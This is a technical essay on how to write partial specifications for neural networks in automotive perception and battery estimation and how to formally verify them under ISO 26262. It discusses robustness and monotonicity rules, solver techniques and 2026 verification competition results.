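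A perception network is easier to specify when its output is a physical quantity. A lane-keeping network, for example, estimates the car's position in the lane, which engineers can also measure by other means. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which give, for each true state of the vehicle, a set containing every output the network may produce. Researchers have built such contracts from data for lane keeping and automated landing. For a pedestrian detector, someone would have to label the true state by eye, because no instrument measures whether something is a pedestrian.

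### A gate that requires programming where it is possible

Salay and Czarnecki propose a new requirement, MLIN1, to stop developers from using machine learning where they could avoid it. At the start of software development, the team must assess whether a programmed component could acceptably implement the safety requirement. If so, they must program it. Under this rule, developers would have to program the wheel-speed comparison.

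Detecting all pedestrians within 10 metres is an example of a requirement that fails the test for programming. Detecting obstacles within 10 metres passes, because lidar or radar with suitable signal processing can detect an object without identifying it. If one component does both, the team should consider splitting it. Sometimes the team can drop the pedestrian requirement, since a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. This doesn't work if a collision is unavoidable and the car has to choose which of two obstacles to hit.

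The obstacle example is probably too optimistic. Spanfelner and colleagues describe a radar-based emergency brake that may mistake a drink can or a gully cover for a car. If "obstacle" includes everything that reflects radar, the car will sometimes brake dangerously hard for a can. Excluding cans brings back the original problem, because someone then has to specify which objects matter. The broader definition is safe only where unnecessary braking does little harm, for instance in a shuttle at walking pace.

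### Specifying the data instead

For functions that pass through the gate, Salay and Czarnecki rewrite the clause on software safety requirements. Their version, 6.4.1ML, requires developers to state the strongest partial specification they can and to write a requirements specification for the training, validation and test data. Under further requirements, developers must verify the collected data against this document and quantify the uncertainty that remains in it.

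The data must cover the range of possible inputs, and the coverage must depend on risk. The data should include more images of a child stepping out between parked cars than of an adult on a distant pavement, even if the adult is a far more common sight, because the network should make fewer errors where they are most dangerous. Salay and Czarnecki reuse the Part 6 methods for deriving test cases to plan this coverage. Developers divide the inputs into classes by characteristics such as lighting, distance and posture, then collect examples from different combinations.

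An assessor can check the data against this document. If the document requires wheelchair users at night and the data contains none, the team has failed a written requirement that it can trace to a hazard. But the list includes only the characteristics the team thought of, and just ten characteristics with four values each give 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. Salay and colleagues themselves doubt that better training data alone could reduce the error rate enough at high ASILs.

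Tracing data requirements to the vehicle's safety goals is hard too. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* uses the example of a car that must identify every stop sign in time to stop comfortably. This requirement does not determine how many images are needed, or of what kind. *The missing link* (2022) found that safety cases for single perception components lacked the argument connecting component performance to the safety of the whole system. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) works through this connection for a network that detects motorway lanes, a much narrower task than detecting pedestrians in a city, and describes itself as the first detailed case study to do so.

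Even perfect data requirements constrain only the data, so a team can meet all of them and still train a network that gets a particular image wrong. The partial specification is the only safeguard against this in 6.4.1ML.

### Requirements based on human performance

A second reply is to set a requirement for the network's behaviour. In *Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance*, Hu, Salay and colleagues (2020) accept that a full specification may not be feasible and propose a minimum instead: if a change to an image makes no difference to people, it should make no difference to the network. They altered one street scene with noise that was too faint for people to see, according to a standard visibility metric. The object detector YOLO v4 then mistook a sign for a traffic light, but it also found a car that it had missed in the original.

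Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, turned the idea into numbers. They measured the visible damage to an image as

Δv = 1 − VIF

where VIF (visual information fidelity) is an existing metric that estimates how good the altered image looks compared with the original. Δv runs from 0 for no visible damage to 1 for complete loss. About 2,000 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, saw images for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether they showed a car. The researchers altered the images in eight ways, such as frost, blur and changed contrast, and looked for the value of Δv at which people's accuracy dropped significantly. For frost it was 0.84, for colour jitter only 0.48.

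Each threshold t gives a requirement that a program can check:

accuracy on altered images with Δv ≤ t ≥ accuracy on the original images

A second requirement concerns consistency. The network should give the same answer before and after the change, which developers can test without labels.

None of the 13 networks that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test is very strict. It adds 1.645 standard deviations to the measured drop in accuracy and passes a network only if the total is zero or less, so even a network whose accuracy didn't change would usually fail. ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, fell only from 99.53% to 99.08% under noise, though another network, tested on low-resolution images, lost eight percentage points under changed contrast.

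*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence of a real gap because it compares networks with people directly. In tests with 7,718 participants, 16 object categories and 14 types of image corruption, no tested network matched people over the whole range from intact to unrecognisable, though a few did slightly better than people at particular levels of corruption.

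These requirements come closer than data requirements to what Part 6 calls for, because they apply to images that nobody has collected yet, and a tester can generate as many of those images as needed. But they constrain averages, so a network can pass while failing on the same few pedestrians every time. They also measure performance only relative to the original images, so a network that does badly on those can still pass. In a small worked example from Hu and colleagues, ResNet50 classifies only one in three of the original images correctly, does equally badly on the brightened and darkened versions, and satisfies the accuracy requirement.

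The thresholds hold only for images like those in the experiment. The frost threshold fell from 0.84 to 0.61 when the researchers switched to the low-resolution images, so a carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with its own cameras and roads. The damage metric also works only for changes to pixels, such as noise and blur. Hu and colleagues left open how to write a requirement for a pedestrian who changes clothes or is partly in shadow.

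## Which formal properties can be stated without a complete specification?

Where a complete specification is out of reach, engineers can still write a partial one. Salay and Czarnecki express it as a pair of conditions. The precondition P selects some inputs, and the postcondition Q restricts what the network f may output for them:

for all inputs x: P(x) ⇒ Q(x, f(x))

For a network that compares two wheel-speed readings, x1 and x2, the formula y = |x1 − x2| is a complete specification of the output y. The rule that y must lie between 0 and 1 is only partial, since it would allow an output of 0.7 for two identical readings. Even so, it applies to infinitely many pairs of readings, more than any set of test cases can cover.

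*Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia, Desai and colleagues, 2018) catalogues the properties that researchers had stated for networks. Some, such as fairness in loan decisions, have little to do with braking or steering. The kinds that matter for a car come from this catalogue, from Salay and Czarnecki, and from later work. Solvers can try to prove many of them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard file format in which developers give such properties to the solvers.

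### Rules about a single output

The simplest rule is an output bound. A network that estimates a battery's state of charge, the share of its capacity that remains, must satisfy

0 ≤ f(x) ≤ 1

This follows from the definition of the quantity. It mentions only the output, so it works for any kind of input, including pixels. It keeps absurd values away from the rest of the software, but an estimate of 0.3 for a full battery is within the bounds, and a charger that relied on it would keep charging. *Automotive Battery Pack Standards and Design Characteristics* (2025) gives ASIL C as an example rating for preventing overcharge and ASIL D for preventing fire. To exclude the low estimate, engineers need a precondition about the battery, for example that a cell at rest with a voltage v above some value v_high is nearly full:

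v ≥ v_high ⇒ f(x) ≥ 0.9

For a classifier, the rules can take the form of necessary and sufficient conditions. Salay and Czarnecki's example of a necessary condition is that a pedestrian is under 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall:

f(x) = pedestrian ⇒ height(x) < 8 ft

The requirement that a reported pedestrian be a plausible size for a person can be stated from general knowledge about people. It helps to prevent the car from braking for a lamp post, but it can't prevent missed pedestrians, because a detector that reports no one satisfies it. It also can't be stated in terms of raw pixels, because a nearby child and a more distant adult can fill the same number of them. Checking the requirement therefore takes the object's distance as well as its outline.

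If a condition is sufficient for being a pedestrian, the network must report anything that meets it as a pedestrian. This requirement would rule out some missed pedestrians, but the obvious candidate for such a condition, the list of body parts, is subject to the grounding problem.

Other rules require the outputs to be consistent with each other. Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022), in *ROAD-R*, wrote 243 of them for a set of 22 driving videos in which each road user or traffic light can carry any of 41 labels. A typical one states that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once:

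¬(red ∧ green)

Such rules come from logic and knowledge of roads. They suit camera networks well because they don't refer to the image, and enforcing them keeps contradictory information from reaching the car's path-planning software. Consistent training labels were not enough to produce consistent outputs. The human labels on the videos obeyed all 243 rules, but six networks trained on them broke at least one rule in more than 90% of their predictions.

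### Rules that compare two inputs

Many useful rules describe how the output should respond when the input changes. To find a violation, a tester has to compare two runs of the network but doesn't need to know the right answer for either input. Seshia and colleagues class these rules as hyperproperties, meaning that no single run can show a violation. Because two runs are enough, they expect that verifying such rules is, in theory, not much harder than verifying ordinary ones.

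An invariant is a change g to the input that should leave the output alone. An equivariant is a change that should alter the output in a matching way, g′:

invariance: f(g(x)) = f(x)

equivariance: f(g(x)) = g′(f(x))

If g shifts the image one pixel to the right, a classifier should still find the pedestrian, and a detector should move its box around the pedestrian by one pixel. These rules come from knowing what is irrelevant to the task. They address the hazard that the network detects a pedestrian in one part of the image but misses the same pedestrian in another. Developers can state the rules in terms of pixels when g is a pixel operation such as a shift. Even then, the rules need a precondition, because a shift can push a pedestrian at the edge out of the image.

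Snow or different clothing is harder, because no formula adds them to a photograph. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using another trained network to generate the altered images. Seshia and colleagues would instead write the rule over a description of the scene, with the positions of cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road. A rendering procedure R turns the description s into an image:

s ≈ s′ ⇒ f(R(s)) ≈ f(R(s′))

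Here ≈ means "is similar to". The rule then says something about real roads only to the extent that R produces realistic images.

Local robustness is the property that researchers have studied most. It requires the network to give the same answer for every input within a small distance ε of a chosen input x0:

‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x0)

The distance might be the largest change to any one pixel. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) traces interest in this property to the discovery that changes too small for people to see can alter the decisions of very accurate networks. The property is easy to state over pixels because it needs only an image and a maximum distance, and it addresses the hazard of sensor noise causing a network to miss a pedestrian.

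The property applies only near the chosen images. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, a 2024 experience report, notes that finding the right regions of the input space can be a problem in practice. Nobody has a mathematical definition of a realistic road image, so developers usually settle for small regions around the images they have collected.

Monotonicity means that more of one thing must never produce less of another:

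x ≤ x′ ⇒ f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Suppose a network decides how hard to brake from the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed. At a given distance, a higher closing speed must never lead to weaker braking. This rule comes from physics. It requires inputs with a meaningful order, which pixels lack, because a brighter pixel isn't in itself stronger evidence of a pedestrian than a darker one.

According to *Data-Driven Compositional Safety Verification of Interconnected Monotone Systems* (2026), developers can make a network monotone by allowing no negative weights and using only activation functions that never decrease. Monotonicity also makes other rules easier to check. If raising any input never lowers the output, the output is highest when all the inputs are highest, so one calculation there gives an upper bound for the whole range. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026)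 uses a similar effect to replace a check over a continuous space with a finite number of checks at its boundary. Its largest example, a model of coupled oscillators, has 13,659 state variables. However, the method requires the modelled system itself to be monotone, and some of a car's behaviour is not.

The last kind of rule limits how fast the output may change. The usual version, called a Lipschitz condition, limits the change in the output relative to the change in the input:

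‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

A small L keeps a slight sensor error from causing a jerk of the steering wheel. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (2025) uses such a limit in a driving controller, where a network calculates how far the controller may relax its constraints. L follows from the largest physically acceptable relaxation, and developers can enforce the limit during training or check it afterwards.

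A related rule limits how much the output can change over time. A battery that takes at least 20 minutes to fill or empty cannot gain or lose more than 1/1200 of its capacity in a second, so the estimated charge shouldn't either. Both rules make sense for physical quantities. For pixel inputs, a developer can write the Lipschitz formula but cannot derive L from a safety goal, and a detector's output has to change abruptly when someone steps out from behind a van.

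### Chassis control and battery estimation

A voltage or a wheel speed has a unit and a possible range, its values can be ordered, and engineers usually have at least a rough physical model of how it relates to the output. They therefore have more to base rules on than they do with an array of pixels.

In 2021, Burton, Kurzidem and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Chassis Control Functions*, described a function that the research institute Fraunhofer IKS and the carmaker Porsche had studied. Microphones in the wheel housings record tyre noise, and a trained classifier decides whether the road is dry. The chassis control adapts to the available grip. An earlier version had needed only ordinary quality management, because the vehicle software limited the effect of the classifier's answer. To get more benefit from the function, the team considered loosening those limits,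 which led to an ASIL B requirement:

road is not dry ⇒ f(x) ≠ dry

The opposite error, treating a dry road as wet, is harmless because it only makes the car more cautious. The team could therefore default to "not dry" whenever the signals conflicted.

Burton and colleagues chose a classifier that is much simpler than a neural network. It extracts features from the sound, measures their distance from a learned prototype of a dry road, and outputs "dry" only if the distance is below a threshold. Engineers could inspect the prototype, and a small change in one feature could not cause a drastic change in the output. The team used this continuity to argue, without a formal proof, that the classifier was robust, and relied on that argument to reduce field testing. They expected such arguments to be harder to make for deep neural networks. Their classifier also generalised poorly to completely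 new types of road surface.

The study is often a better precedent for choosing a function than for choosing an input. The precondition of the ASIL B rule is a fact about the road, and nobody can list all the sounds a wet road can make. The properties of tyres, surfaces and air that affect the sound produced too many combinations to test, so the team pruned them by expert judgement. The requirement was manageable largely because one of the two answers is always safe. A pedestrian detector has no such answer, because reporting a pedestrian everywhere would make the car brake in moving traffic.

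Battery estimation is closer to a case where the inputs help in stating a property. Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, examined a neural network that estimates the state of charge from voltage, current and temperature. It receives 900 numbers for each estimate, but these are only three quantities measured over 300 time steps. The most severe hazard, battery gases entering the passenger compartment, is linked to estimates that are too low. The rule about a cell with a high resting voltage targets that error, and its precondition uses only quantities that the network receives.

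Skoglund and colleagues tested the network by fixing single bits of the input data at 0 or 1. Errors in the voltage disturbed the estimate most and errors in the temperature least, even though fixing bits at 0 had distorted the temperature data more than the other two inputs. They attribute this to an opaque internal weighting of the inputs. A separate rate limit for each input would make that weighting a requirement by stating in advance how far an error in that input may move the estimate.

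They also write that formal methods cannot determine whether such an opaque model meets its safety requirements, but this is too pessimistic for this kind of network. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (2023) had already formally analysed a battery network with noise of 1% to 10% of the mean signal.

Where engineers have a good physical model, they can go further and limit the estimation error itself:

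|f(x) − true value| ≤ e

*Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers* (2026) derives such a bound for networks that reconstruct a system's hidden state from measurements. The bound applies to the error that remains once the estimate has settled, and a solver can certify the quantities the bound depends on. The experiments covered two textbook oscillators, which are far simpler than a vehicle, but cars involve estimation problems of the same general type. *Cross-Vehicle Transferability of Lateral Velocity Estimation on Production Vehicles* (2026), for instance, is about estimating a car's sideways speed.

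*Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) remarks that anyone who could fully specify a network's correct behaviour would probably not need the network. Under Salay and Czarnecki's proposed gate, MLIN1, developers would have to program a fully specifiable function instead of training a network. Strong partial specifications are therefore most useful for functions like battery estimation, where physics rules out many wrong answers but ageing and temperature make the exact formula hard to write.

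### Passing every rule and missing every pedestrian

Consider a pedestrian classifier that ignores the image and always answers "no pedestrian". Take any image x0 and any distance ε, and test it for local robustness:

‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε ⇒ f(x) = f(x0)

Both f(x) and f(x0) are "no pedestrian", so the rule holds for every image in the test set and for changes of any size. The classifier is perfectly robust by this measure, even though it misses every pedestrian.

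Global robustness is a stricter property that requires the same stability around every possible input. Izza and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness*, argue that no classifier with real-valued inputs can satisfy it unless the classifier is constant. Blending an image that the network labels as a pedestrian into one that it doesn't, in steps smaller than ε, must produce two consecutive images with different labels, and that pair violates the property. In one of their examples, a single-input classifier that gets all five of its training examples right switches class at about 0.695, so inputs of 0.69 and 0.70 get different answers.

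The usual fix is to compare the output with the correct label of x0. The constant classifier then fails near every image that shows a pedestrian. It still passes near all the others, so if 900 of 1,000 test images show an empty road, its robustness score is 90%. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) discusses a definition that would avoid this problem by requiring the network to give the true answer for each altered input. But checking that requires the true answer for inputs nobody has labelled, which a complete specification would provide.

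The wheel-speed network shows that combining several kinds of rule doesn't necessarily help. The table gives the results of applying five rules to three bad networks: the one with a first weight of 0.98, the one that computes only ReLU(x1 − x2), and one that always outputs 0.

| Rule | Weight of 0.98 | Only ReLU(x1 − x2) | Always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y lies between 0 and 1 | passes | passes | passes |
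| Swapping the readings leaves y unchanged | fails | fails | passes |
| Raising the higher reading never lowers y | passes | passes | passes |
| y changes by no more than the two readings together | passes | passes | passes |
| If the readings differ by 0.2 or more, y is at least 0.1 | passes | fails | fails |

Checking the swapping rule detects two faulty networks without using the formula |x1 − x2|. For example, the network with the weight of 0.98 outputs 0.284 for readings of 0.8 and 0.5 but 0.3 when they are swapped. The constant network would miss every skid, yet it passes the first four rules. It fails only the fifth, because that rule specifies which inputs are dangerous and requires the network to react to them.

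Engineers can write rules like the fifth when the inputs are physical quantities. Cordeiro and colleagues describe one for an experimental aircraft collision-avoidance network whose five inputs include the distance and angle to the other aircraft. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network must not advise that there is no conflict. The equivalent rule for a camera network would begin "if there is a pedestrian ahead", and nobody can write that condition in terms of pixel values.

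*ROAD-R* shows how much remains unspecified without such a rule. Its 243 constraints reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2.2 trillion to about 5 million, but a model that gave every object the labels of one particular car would still satisfy all of them. Giunchiglia and colleagues modified their networks so that the outputs always satisfied the constraints. The best modified network scored 31.8 out of 100 on the standard measure of detection accuracy, only slightly above the 30.8 of its unmodified version, which violated constraints in at least 92% of its predictions.

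Adding time to the rule does not remove the problem either. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, wrote a rule for a camera-based detector in a driving simulator. A simplified version is

always: (distance < 30 m and labelled pedestrian) ⇒ within 0.1 s, confidence > 0.8

In 100 deliberately difficult scenes, the detector failed in 31. Checking the full rule while the simulated car drove revealed 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, so the rule's precondition was false and the rule did not apply. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled a statue. This rule can be checked in a simulator, because the software that draws the scene contains the true label of each object, but on the road a program would first have to recognise the pedestrian.

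Some researchers try to supply the missing precondition with a second network. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes "specification networks", trained to recognise a concept such as a stop sign or a pedestrian, which a rule can then refer to:

g(x) = pedestrian ahead ⇒ f(x) = brake

A certification body such as TÜV could provide g as a common reference. The rule is of the right kind because a driving network that never brakes would fail it. But developers train g on examples too. If f and g both overlook a person in a wheelchair, the precondition is false for that image, so proving the rule gives no assurance about f's behavior on it.

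Language models may speed up the drafting of rules. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests using them to propose candidate rules from regulations, safety cases and incident reports, which would then go through formal checks and human review. That could produce a longer list with fewer accidental omissions, such as the statue rule. Each new rule about pedestrians would still need a way to determine from the pixels when it applies.

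## What does formal verification at ASIL C and D prove about a trained network?

Existing programs can prove that networks with millions of weights meet partial specifications. Part 6 has a row for such proofs, formal verification, and two nearby rows, semi-formal verification and static analysis based on abstract interpretation, cover techniques that the same programs use. The marks below are from the 2018 edition, as reproduced in Ansys' *ISO26262* (2022), a handbook for users of the company's design tools.

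| Method | 2011 row | 2018 row | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal verification | Table 9, 1c | Table 7, 1d | + | + | ++ | ++ |
| Formal verification | Table 9, 1d | Table 7, 1e | o | o | + | + |
| Abstract interpretation | Table 9, 1h ("semantic code analysis") | Table 7, 1i | + | + | + | + |

Table 4 of the 2018 edition and Table 6 of the 2011 edition also list formal verification, with the same marks, among the methods for checking the software architecture. A proof at the architecture level concerns how components work together, for example whether the braking software can ever act on an outdated detection. If the network is a single software unit, only the table for software units applies to its weights.

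### Leaving the proof out

At ASIL D, ISO highly recommends ten of the fourteen methods in Table 7, but formal verification isn't one of them. The entries are alternatives, so a team can omit formal verification if it explains why its other methods meet the requirement. NVIDIA omits pair programming this way in *Traceability to ISO 26262*, a row-by-row compliance argument for software written in the provable programming language SPARK. ISO recommends pair programming at every ASIL, but NVIDIA leaves it out because its engineers work in different places and at different speeds. NVIDIA also concludes that it can decide where to use formal notations, because ISO recommends them but doesn't highly recommend them.

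For a neural network, though, the proof is more important than you would expect from its mark. ISO wrote three of the ten highly recommended methods (inspection, control flow analysis and data flow analysis) for code, so the team needs something in their place. A footnote to Table 7 allows control flow and data flow analysis to form part of formal verification. Since a network verifier calculates which values can reach each neuron, a team could reasonably claim that it also covers data flow analysis.

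NVIDIA similarly exempts proven code from its limit on complexity because it considers that the proof has already dealt with the risk, although ISO 26262 highly recommends low complexity at every ASIL. But NVIDIA's engineers still check by hand that the formal requirements of each proven unit are complete and correct. The developers of a pedestrian detector can't do that, so a proof can replace much less of their other work.

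### What the three rows mean for a network

Salay and Czarnecki interpret formal verification as proving that a partial specification follows from the trained model. They describe semi-formal verification as a mix of formal and other techniques, such as testing, and suggest falsification, an efficient search for inputs that produce a wrong output.

A common way to search is to start from some input and calculate how a small change in each input number would affect the output. The program then shifts the input in the direction that brings it closer to breaking the property, and repeats. Training uses the same calculation to change the weights instead of the input.

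The wheel-speed network whose first weight is 0.98 must have an error of at most 0.01. For readings of 0.4 and 0.3, it outputs 0.092 instead of 0.1, an acceptable error of 0.008. The error grows with the first reading, so the search increases that reading. At 0.51 and 0.3, the error is 0.0102, which breaks the requirement.

If the search starts at 0.3 and 0.4 instead, the output is exactly right. Small changes to either reading leave the error at zero, so the program has no direction to follow. It has to try many starting points, and a violation may still exist even if none of them leads to one.

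Abstract interpretation runs a program on sets of possible values instead of single values. The calculated sets include every value that could occur, and possibly some that couldn't, so if every value in the final set is acceptable, the property holds. In ordinary code, this finds faults such as uninitialized variables. In a network, it gives bounds on the output, which can amount to a formal proof. One run of a verifier could therefore support both the formal verification row and the abstract interpretation row, but an assessor should count it as one piece of evidence.

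### Turning the network into constraints

Suppose the developers want to prove that the correct wheel-speed network never outputs more than 1.5 for readings between 0 and 1. They can describe the network to a solver as a list of constraints:

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1

z1 = x1 − x2, z2 = x2 − x1

for each neuron: (z ≤ 0 and h = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and h = z)

y = h1 + h2

The third line is the definition of ReLU. The developers then add the opposite of what they want to prove:

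y > 1.5

Any values that satisfy the whole list are a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the property holds for every pair of readings.

Only the "or" is nonlinear, so once the solver has chosen an option for each neuron, the remaining constraints are linear and easy to solve. Two neurons give four combinations. If both neurons are on, or both are off, the readings must be equal and y is 0. If only the first is on, y is x1 − x2, which is at most 1. If only the second is on, y is x2 − x1, also at most 1. Therefore, y cannot exceed 1.5 in any of them.

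Each additional neuron doubles the number of on/off combinations. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues published in 2017, can often avoid checking most of them. It first solves the linear part of the problem without enforcing the ReLU rule, then repairs the neurons that break the rule. It chooses between "on" and "off" for a neuron only when repairs keep failing.

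### Bounds and case splits

The fastest current verifiers mostly work by computing bounds. The simplest version follows an interval through the network. If the readings x1 and x2 both lie between 0 and 1, then x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 both lie between −1 and 1. ReLU replaces negative values with 0, so h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1. Their sum, y, therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This result neither proves nor disproves that y is at most 1.5. For y to reach 2, h1 and h2 would both have to be 1, which would require x1 to be 1 for one neuron and 0 for the other. The interval calculation includes this impossible case because it doesn't account for both neurons reading the same two sensors.

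Splitting the problem into two cases restores that information:

- If x1 ≥ x2, the second neuron is off. h1 lies between 0 and 1, h2 is 0, and y is at most 1.
- If x1 < x2, the first neuron is off. h2 lies between 0 and 1, h1 is 0, and y is again at most 1.

The two cases cover every pair of readings, so the property is proved.

A better kind of bound makes even this split unnecessary. When z lies between −1 and 1, the ReLU curve never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), which gives

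h1 ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2

h2 ≤ (x2 − x1 + 1)/2

Adding the two lines cancels the readings and leaves y ≤ 1. Unlike an interval, a linear bound keeps the connection to the inputs.

In deep networks, even linear bounds become looser with each layer, so verifiers combine them with splitting. They first calculate bounds for the whole input set. If these don't prove the property, they divide the input set or treat a neuron's on and off states as separate cases, then repeat the calculation for each part. Splitting the input ranges works well for networks with a handful of inputs, but image networks have too many, so verifiers usually split on neurons instead.

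### Results from the 2026 competition

Developers of these tools compete every year on a common set of questions, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on eleven teams and 24 regular benchmarks, up from the eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks that Kaulen and colleagues reported for 2025. The winner, α,β-CROWN, ran on a rented machine with one graphics processor. It answered 3,164 of the 3,373 regular questions (94%), proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

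The table gives its results on six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Average time limit | Proved | Counter-example | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Indoor objects seen by a moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 210 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs in 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
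| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Large photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have become much faster on the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 verification problems within the time limit, many of them in about two seconds.

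A network's size is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every property tested on the network with 138 million parameters but failed on 77 of the 200 tested on transformers a fraction of that size. Some of the properties of the large network let only a single pixel vary. With so little variation in the input, most neurons stay either on or off, and the verifier has few cases to split. Transformers also contain functions that are harder to bound than ReLU.

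The overall figure of 94% is inflated by questions about tiny sentence classifiers. These make up almost a third of the total (1,080), and α,β-CROWN answered them all. It answered 91% of the rest. More than a third of its answers were counterexamples, which help developers find faults but do not support the case for using the network in a car.

The benchmarks closest to driving gave mixed results. α,β-CROWN settled all 50 questions about an adaptive cruise control, proving 34 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 16. It also proved 66 of 72 properties of a simplified object detector, but that detector takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels. No tool proved any property of the three traffic sign networks, which use only +1 and −1 as weights in most layers to save computing power. Two of these networks recognise more than 95% of German signs correctly, so high accuracy did not make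 them robust.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them less accurate. One such network in the competition recognises 83.5% of its test images, and α,β-CROWN could prove that its answer stays correct for 66.0% when every colour value may change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8 steps, recognises 57.2% and has a proof for 35.5%. A carmaker would have to show that the gain in provable robustness outweighs the additional missed objects.

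The properties are also becoming more varied. The new version of the competition's file format, unlike the older one, can directly describe rules that compare two runs of the same network, such as monotonicity. The leading tools found a counterexample for all 50 monotonicity questions about the aircraft networks. Developers who need a network to obey such a rule should probably build it into the design or the training instead of trying to prove it afterwards.

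The results also indicate that falsification alone can find many counterexamples but can miss hidden ones. A deliberately simple entry called SuperSimple runs the kind of search described above, then calculates bounds once without splitting. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many, partly because it returned answers for just 17 benchmarks. On one benchmark, whose creators had hidden counterexamples where searches tend to miss them, it found none, while α,β-CROWN found 45. A search that takes little compute is therefore a sensible first step for a team at ASIL C or D, and fits the semi-formal row that ISO highly recommends, but an unsuccessful search is weak evidence that the network is safe.

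### What a proof leaves open

The proof that y is at most 1.5 is complete, but it provides almost no evidence of safety, since a network that always outputs 0 also satisfies the property. An assessor has to trace the proved property back to a hazard, as with any other software requirement.

The set of inputs limits the proof just as much, especially for camera networks. A proof about a camera network usually covers only a small set of images close to one that the developers have collected. In the benchmark of indoor objects, the camera moves by distances such as 0.01 mm.

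Verifying the network on more of these small sets doesn't extend the proof to everything the camera will record. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 108,000 in an hour. If a verifier needed 100 seconds for each, one machine would take 125 days to check that hour. The proofs would cover only images almost identical to the ones recorded, and the next hour of driving would produce images outside those sets.

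AbsInt, a supplier of static analysis tools, advises developers to run static verification first and then test the properties it does not settle. This works for a battery estimator, where proving a few rules about voltage and charge can exclude the most dangerous errors, but a pedestrian detector would still depend on tests for nearly everything.

A proof also applies only to the network that the verifier analysed, and the network in the car may differ from it. Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of operations can change a result. In the 32-bit format common for networks, (16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 16,777,217. Subtracting first gives the correct answer, 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such differences and behave differently on different computers.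 These networks misled every verifier tested.

Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a network like that. A more practical concern is that carmakers often convert weights to a coarser number format so the network runs faster on the vehicle's chip. If the conversion changed the first weight of the wheel-speed network from 1 to 0.98, a proof that the original's error never exceeds 0.01 would no longer hold. Developers should therefore verify the converted weights. They can also run the analysed network and the one on the chip on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This resembles the back-to-back test in Table 7, but it checks only the inputs they try.

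Rounding caused a contradiction even in the competition. On the 50 cruise-control questions, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs and 16 counterexamples, while two other tools reported 17 counterexamples, so at least one property was reported as both proved and violated. The organisers penalised nobody, probably because of their rule for borderline cases. A counterexample earns full points if the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the property, but such a borderline case doesn't count as a refutation of another tool's proof. Developers can reduce this problem by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one they need.

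### Errors in the verifier

A verifier is a large program and can contain bugs. The Safety-Critical Rust Consortium points out that development tools need qualification under Clause 11 of Part 8. Engineers assign each tool a confidence level from 1 to 3, based on whether a malfunction could introduce a fault or fail to detect one, and on how likely they are to notice the malfunction. NVIDIA uses tools that their supplier has qualified for ASIL D wherever the level is 2 or 3. A network verifier would probably belong at level 3, where the demands are highest, because if it wrongly reports a proof, little else in the process may reveal the mistake.

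A false proof from a verifier is more dangerous than a false counterexample. Developers can run a counterexample through the network and see at once whether it is real, but they can't check a false proof this way, so the fault stays in the product.

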